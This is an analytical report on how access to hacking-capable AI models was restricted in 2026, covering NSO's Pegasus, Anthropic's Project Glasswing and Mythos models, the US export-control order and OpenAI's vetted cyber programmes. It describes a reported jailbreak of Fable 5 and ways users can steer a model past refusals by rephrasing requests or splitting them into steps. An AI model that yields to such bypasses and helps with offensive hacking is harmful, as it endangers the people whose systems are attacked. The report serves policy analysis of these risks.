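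That month Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. It said that fewer than ten users, most in Jordan and Lebanon, had received malicious links, including one that imitated the website of the broadcaster France 24. Hamilton refused on 16 October 2026. WhatsApp had relied on one Meta engineer, who used technical traces to link 23 new accounts to NSO, but it withheld details of how he had done so to avoid helping spyware makers escape detection. The judge called that "a calculated risk" and found the evidence insufficient, as Smalley reported in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). She also held that the injunction had restricted NSO from creating new accounts but had not clearly banned it from using existing ones, according to Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*.

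Individual victims have had less success in court. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, a federal court in California dismissed a case brought by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, on 30 September 2026, and the journalists plan to appeal. *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (2026), a law article that uses NSO as its case study, argues that people targeted by NSO's customers outside the United States sued in American courts because neither national rules nor international norms had meaningfully constrained the industry.

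### Promises, technical limits and diplomacy

NSO's contracts were detailed but weak. The company conceded in 2023 that there were "obvious and serious limits" to what a private firm can require of a sovereign government. Its strongest penalty was to switch Pegasus off, which cost NSO revenue and left the agency with any data it had already taken. NSO could impose that penalty only if someone discovered the misuse, so a promise of proper use, like other checks made before a sale, gave little assurance about how the agency would use Pegasus afterwards.

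Technical limits are more reliable when software can detect what they forbid. Phone numbers carry a country code, so a block on Russian numbers does not rely on Estonia to comply, although it would miss a Russian official who used a foreign number. But a phone number does not show whether its owner is a journalist. In 2021 NSO said it did not yet know whether any technology could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. It later added a blocklist that makes Pegasus uninstall itself from listed devices, but someone has to list a device before it is protected.

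Israel's export licence was the stronger check, because the ministry could overrule both NSO and the customer. According to NSO, the ministry also considers human rights. But if every export of Pegasus needed the ministry's approval, it must have approved the sales that enabled the misuse in Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. It also refused a sale to Ukraine. These decisions suggest that Israel gave more weight to its foreign relations than to how a customer would behave.

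A state licence therefore cannot replace a company's own vetting. A company that needs a licence also cannot guarantee its customers lasting access. Israel restricted Estonia's use of Pegasus after Estonia had made a down payment, and the US government similarly cut off Anthropic's existing foreign users in June 2026.

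## How Anthropic chose the first users of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Unlike NSO, it didn't need an export licence to choose who could use its product. In June it added about 150 more organisations. In August it began offering customers what a successor, Mythos 5, finds in their code, without giving them the model.

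### The evidence of danger

In the system card, the technical report that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed its decision to a "large increase in capabilities". It was most worried about the increase in hacking ability.

Anthropic's launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three examples of what the model had found. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The third was a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, which the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.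 Anthropic said the model had worked almost entirely without human steering. The software's maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

Axios reported that Anthropic had also privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

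The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results after the launch, so they support Anthropic's decision more than they explain it. AISI gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

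A real attack requires many such steps in a row. AISI therefore also built a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

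These simulations were easier than real networks because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody gave it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Its results are therefore stronger evidence of danger to small firms than to a bank like JPMorgan Chase.

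Some specialists thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* relays the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

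Anthropic partly agreed, writing in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore rests mainly on its skill at exploiting flaws, and AISI's results support the view that it was better at this than earlier models. But if a competitor's model had nearly caught up within a couple of months, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders only a little more time.

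### The first 50 organisations

Anthropic named 11 outside partners at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 others, identifying them only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure.

Anthropic said it chose these partners because their systems make up a very large part of the world's "shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could try to get in. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, including a small clinic that no AI developer would vet for access. Giving access to a few customers can therefore protect many people, and a small group is easier to supervise.

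The partners could use the model to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, and to run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $125 per million output tokens. It promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

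The partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which at first restricted what they could tell outsiders about their findings and so limited how widely others could benefit. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

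The same article counts the Pentagon among the participants. Its presence raises the security dilemma in a way that a bank's does not.

### Unauthorised access through a vendor

A handful of people gained access to Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval on the day it was announced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports, citing Bloomberg, that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access on 23 April, more than two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

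David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had legitimate access, and he expected the risk to grow with each organisation that joined. He inferred that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this intrusion.

The incident exposed a gap in selecting users by organisation, because choosing partners carefully did not stop intruders from getting in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Hosting the model lets a developer cut off intruders, but only after someone has detected them.

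### The White House objection

In late April Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. An administration official told Bloomberg the same that night (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

The government was concerned about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing with the government how to bring more parties in (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

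The two sides were also in a wider dispute. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified work had broken down earlier in the year, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries. By late April the White House was trying to mend relations, partly because government agencies had begun testing Mythos. So outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the objection was about the risk of a wider release.

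On 2 June, five weeks after the White House reportedly opposed an expansion of the programme, Anthropic added about twice as many organisations as the White House had objected to. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, but did not explain what had changed. The objection may have delayed the expansion or altered the list of organisations. It had less force than an Israeli export licence because it was an opinion that Anthropic could try to change through negotiation. Ten days after the expansion, the government issued a formal order, and Anthropic suspended its newest models.

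### The June criteria

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) contains the nearest thing to a published set of selection criteria. It also leaves a good deal out.

| Criterion | What Anthropic said | What it did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | An attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people | How it made the estimate, and what the remaining partners had to show |
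| **Security** | Each new organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access | What the requirements are, and who checks them |
| **Sector** | The new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had largely missed | How it divided the places among sectors |
| **Role** | Many members are vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on | The names of the new members |
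| **Location** | The group comes from more than 15 countries | Which countries, and which it would refuse |

Anthropic also did not say how it chose between organisations that met all the criteria, how many it had turned down, or whether a rejected applicant could appeal. NSO published more about its own vetting, which gave its critics more information to use.

The harm criterion covers the damage from an attack on the customer, but not the damage if the customer or one of its employees used the model to attack somebody else. The security requirements presumably reduce the risk of theft, but nothing Anthropic published addresses a customer's intentions. This omission matters little when the customer is a company that maintains hospital software, but it matters more when the customer is a government.

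Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the number of users after the expansion at more than 200 companies and governments. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also reportedly due to get access, though the terms were still under negotiation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

A threshold of 100 million people also favours big suppliers over the organisations that depend on them. A regional hospital would fall far short of it. The hospital benefits only if its software supplier is in the programme, fixes the flaw and sends out an update, and the hospital installs it. AISI's tests suggest that weakly defended organisations like this one are most at risk from such a model.

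Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme. Other organisations had no comparable public way to join Glasswing, and Axios reported that they had spent two months lobbying Anthropic. Anthropic was then preparing a formal trusted access programme. It launched that programme in October and moved the Glasswing members into it.

None of the published criteria covers how a rival state would interpret the release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written in the spring when the users were mostly American, argues that the programme had sidelined European allies and would alarm China and Russia, because their companies could not use Mythos to prepare and their governments would fear that the United States was using such models for hacking. The article expects Chinese AI companies to have more at stake in keeping pace with American ones as a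 result. Anthropic may have added to the concern by arguing in its launch statement that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader in Beijing could reasonably doubt that the programme was purely defensive. The article's claim about Chinese companies is a prediction about incentives, though, and they had strong reasons to catch up before Glasswing existed.

Judged by the sufficiency principle, the harm criterion helps identify which customers need protection, but it does not cap what they receive, since each gets a model that can write exploits as well as find flaws.

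### Selling the findings without the model

Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months of June, possibly without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing was reaching only about 200 organisations, and vetting the rest one by one would have taken far too long.

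On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing.

Anthropic then moved to sell those skills in a more limited form. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, which was in public testing for customers on its Enterprise plan. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced that security companies would build the model into their own tools.

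Direct access to Mythos 5 is riskier than access through Claude Security because the user can steer the model. They can rephrase a refused request, break it into steps that each look harmless, or ask for an exploit after receiving a list of flaws. Claude Security customers can only select code for Mythos 5 to scan. The model returns a list of flaws, giving each one's type, a severity rating, a rating of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix.

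After the scan, the customer works on fixes in a separate coding tool that runs whichever models the organisation already has, so buying a scan does not provide wider access to Mythos 5. A person must approve every patch. In the partners' tools, Mythos 5 is similarly meant to do one defined task in the background and return a patch or a security alert.

Some risk remains because attackers can also use a list of flaws. A customer could scan an open-source library that thousands of companies run, or code stolen from a competitor, and a skilled person could then write the exploit by hand or with another model. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but its August announcement does not explain how it checks ownership. The product mostly removes the model's help with exploitation, which is a substantial gain if exploitation is what sets Mythos apart.

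This form of delivery also let Anthropic be less selective about customers, because it was supplying less. An Enterprise customer does not have to show that an attack on its code would affect 100 million people.

Anthropic also stood to make money. The Decoder pointed out in June, when Claude Security still ran on a weaker model, that Anthropic was in effect selling protection against the threat it was publicising through Glasswing. The threat may be real, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress it, which makes outside evidence like AISI's more valuable.

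### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic's best-known result is the number of flaws its partners found in their own software. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company counted more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

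Anthropic did not say what share of the 10,000 flaws had been independently confirmed or patched. It cited the industry's convention of keeping a new flaw private for up to 90 days so that the software's owner can fix it first.

More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The figures below are from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard as of 2 November. They cover flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

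| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone checks it. The outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that review, so some may be false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

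The share has barely moved since May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%. The May figure leaves out less serious flaws, so the two are not strictly comparable. Anthropic said then that it expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports were recent. Many patches did follow, but new reports came in about as fast. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

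*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also questions Anthropic's counts. Garrity checked them about five months into the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

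The disagreement over severity is also a reason to be cautious about the partners' 10,000, though Anthropic has not said who rated those. In June, Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. The dashboard has since addressed part of that complaint for open-source code, but not for the partners' software.

Deterrence by denial depends far more on how many flaws are patched than on how many are found. Anthropic had estimated that competitors would catch up in 6 to 12 months. By 2 November, five months into that period, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

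The partners may have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects, since companies can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model. This suggests that open-source repair is slow more because of a shortage of people than because of limited access to Mythos.

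## The US export-control order of June 2026

Between 12 and 30 June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of customers for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government first restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so it cut off all customers. Two weeks later the government instead approved a list of organisations, which was closer to how Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing.

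### The sequence of events

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government could choose those partners together. The relevant section did not authorise a mandatory licence.

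A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

On 12 June, Amazon warned senior White House officials of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

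Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign person access to either model, including foreign employees in its American offices. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the department had threatened criminal charges.

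The table shows who could use each model as the rules changed.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | Selected partners | General public |
| **12 June, under the letter** | No foreign person without a licence | No foreign person without a licence |
| **12 June, in practice** | No customers | No customers |
| **26 June** | Approved organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
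| **30 June** | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | Commerce lifts the licence requirement; worldwide access returns on 1 July |

Lutnick attached commitments when he lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

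### Nationality as a criterion

The order covered anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the US. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users the order covered, because a Claude account has no equivalent of the phone country code that let Israel block Russian numbers in Pegasus.

Checking customers' passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem, because many people use Claude through other companies' software, which passes their requests to Anthropic automatically. If a sales firm in Ohio builds Fable 5 into an internal tool, its staff in India may use the model without an Anthropic account. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to trace all such connections, including those made by software agents.

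Nationality is easier to verify than a customer's purpose, but it is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. The order allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, at least on paper, but excluded Canadian programmers, the UK's AI Security Institute and some of Anthropic's own researchers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a ban on foreign staff could keep out people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

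The exemption of 26 June largely abandoned the criterion for Mythos 5. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations, Annex A, and allowed their foreign employees to use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Americans at unlisted companies could not use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It went to a small number of known organisations, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on safeguards that the government thought people could bypass.

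### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the administration's case publicly. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

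In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

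Anthropic admitted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to catch misuse through monitoring. To support this monitoring, it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

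Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous.

Outsiders cannot settle the factual dispute without seeing the government's evidence. Anthropic's account of the demonstration may be accurate but incomplete, because a bypass that exposes trivial flaws in one program might expose serious flaws in another. The government's case has a bigger gap, because withdrawing Fable 5 left the danger largely in place if GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had tested all models against the same standard, in a letter published by the Office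 of Rep. Liccardo.

The jailbreak also cannot explain the controls on Mythos 5, which already had the relevant safeguards lifted. The reported fear that unauthorised people had reached restricted models better explains that part of the order. Some observers also suspected a political motive, since Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

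### Treating access as an export

The Commerce Department used export law, which normally governs what American companies send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Applying these regulations to a model on Anthropic's servers took several steps.

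Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect without the public notice and comment that a general rule needs. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

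Commerce relied on the deemed export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

In the last and most doubtful step, Commerce had to treat remote use of the model as a release of the model itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. BIS had held in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not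 cover it.

Commerce could defend its theory by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually gives away the technology. The Harvard essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export. Commerce could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds this arguable, but the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

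Another difficulty is that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

The theory is strongest for the weights, which are the technology itself. But if a model stays on the developer's servers, a control on weights would affect only the developer's foreign employees, not its customers.

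Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's foreign customers had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore did not rule on whether access to a model is an export.

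### The effect on allies

The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models (Ferren, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*). This appears to be the closest thing to a protest on record from an allied leader. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI.

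Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who used to work on cyber strategy at the Pentagon, argues that the order damaged American security as well as trust. He says the United States needs its allies to protect their networks, especially allies such as Japan, where American bases depend on local power, water and communications. He cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind, which leaves little time to repair software before China has similar tools.

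Defenders probably lost less of that time to the shutdown than this suggests. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. The damage to trust may last longer, because the government kept the power to issue another such order.

The Stimson Center article warns that countries which see this risk may turn to Chinese AI instead. It argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few American companies and agencies, and that openly available models will soon match Mythos anyway. A country that wants protection from a sudden cut-off has good reason to prefer a model it can run on its own machines. Whether many countries will switch is unknown, and an outage of less than three weeks gives little evidence either way.

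Some Europeans thought the "kill switch" reading went too far. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that the order may have been justified or misguided but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. American customers also lost access, which supports his argument. But the motive makes little practical difference to a foreign hospital or bank that depends on the model.

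### GPT-5.6 and the "repeatable process"

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos 5 exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed the public launch. It had already shown its plans and the models' abilities to the government, which asked for the limited release. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved access customer by customer.

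OpenAI said its strongest new model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. So the government had similar reasons for concern about both companies, but it sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Fable 5 was already public. And if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had turned down a request before it received the order.

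The executive order did not authorise mandatory licensing, but the threat of export controls can have much the same effect, because a company that refuses a request may then face an order. Kessler made this fairly explicit in July, telling Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others. It had agreed to the limit as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and hoped to work out "a repeatable process for future model releases" with the administration.

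The administration finished its review framework in August but did not publish it. On 4 August, it went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

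OpenAI may therefore have a process it can repeat, but smaller developers and would-be customers have no way to prepare for it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. By contrast, applicants could read Anthropic's June criteria for Glasswing, although the criteria were incomplete.

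On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and oversight by a committee of independent directors. The accord is voluntary and creates no penalties, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the approach but objects that the accord leaves companies unsure when and on what grounds the government can intervene.

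Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how developers supervise their models and do not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one of 12 June.

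## How OpenAI grants access to its cyber models

OpenAI lets anyone apply to use its less restricted hacking models, whereas Anthropic chose most members of Project Glasswing itself. Applicants prove who they are and explain what security work they do, and OpenAI decides whether to approve them. The program grew to thousands of users during 2026. But OpenAI's strongest models require a further approval, which individuals cannot apply for.

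### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched the program as Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented it together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for hacking and defence. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, individuals could get access by verifying their identity, companies could request it for a whole team, and OpenAI invited some advanced researchers to a separate tier. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the identity check consisted of a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

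On 14 April OpenAI added more access tiers and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to customers in the highest ones. It was OpenAI's first model trained specifically to refuse security work less often. It could also analyse compiled software without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI also gave the model to government testers in the United States and Britain.

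The release came a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Willison called it OpenAI's answer to that model. The timing fits the worry that one developer's selective release pushes a competitor to release sooner. But OpenAI had started its program two months before Glasswing, and it said it was preparing for stronger models of its own. It also kept its checks on customers, so if the two companies were racing, the race was mild.

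GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI released the full version on 22 June. On 10 August it reorganised the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose launch OpenAI had limited in June at the government's request. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, at first to only some Red customers.

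### Objective checks and OpenAI's own judgement

In April OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate for it to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, according to TechRound, a British technology news site. It wanted to rely instead on objective criteria such as strong know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An action plan OpenAI published the same month rejected both unrestricted release and limiting advanced hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. The second approach is a fair description of Glasswing at the time.

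OpenAI argued that the danger of a hacking model depends on who uses it as well as on what it can do. If so, a check that any honest applicant can pass should allow wide access without much added risk. Small security firms could then use the model, not just companies as important as Microsoft.

The criteria OpenAI now publishes are less objective than this principle suggests. It weighs four factors:

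- whether it can verify the applicant's identity and trustworthiness
- the risk
- the intended use
- the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem

A passport can prove identity, but the last factor requires a judgement about how useful the applicant is to others, which probably favours established companies and well-known researchers. Anyone can apply, but OpenAI decides centrally whom to approve and does not say how it weighs the four factors. It can refuse an applicant who has completed every identity and security step, and buying a contract does not guarantee access either.

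None of the four factors explicitly concerns how a rival state would see an approval, although "risk" is broad enough to include it.

### Access levels in November 2026

The table gives the rules on OpenAI's help page as of 21 November 2026.

| Level | Models | Tasks | Who may apply | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard use** | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary safeguards | Secure code review, patching, planning defences | No application needed | None specific to security work |
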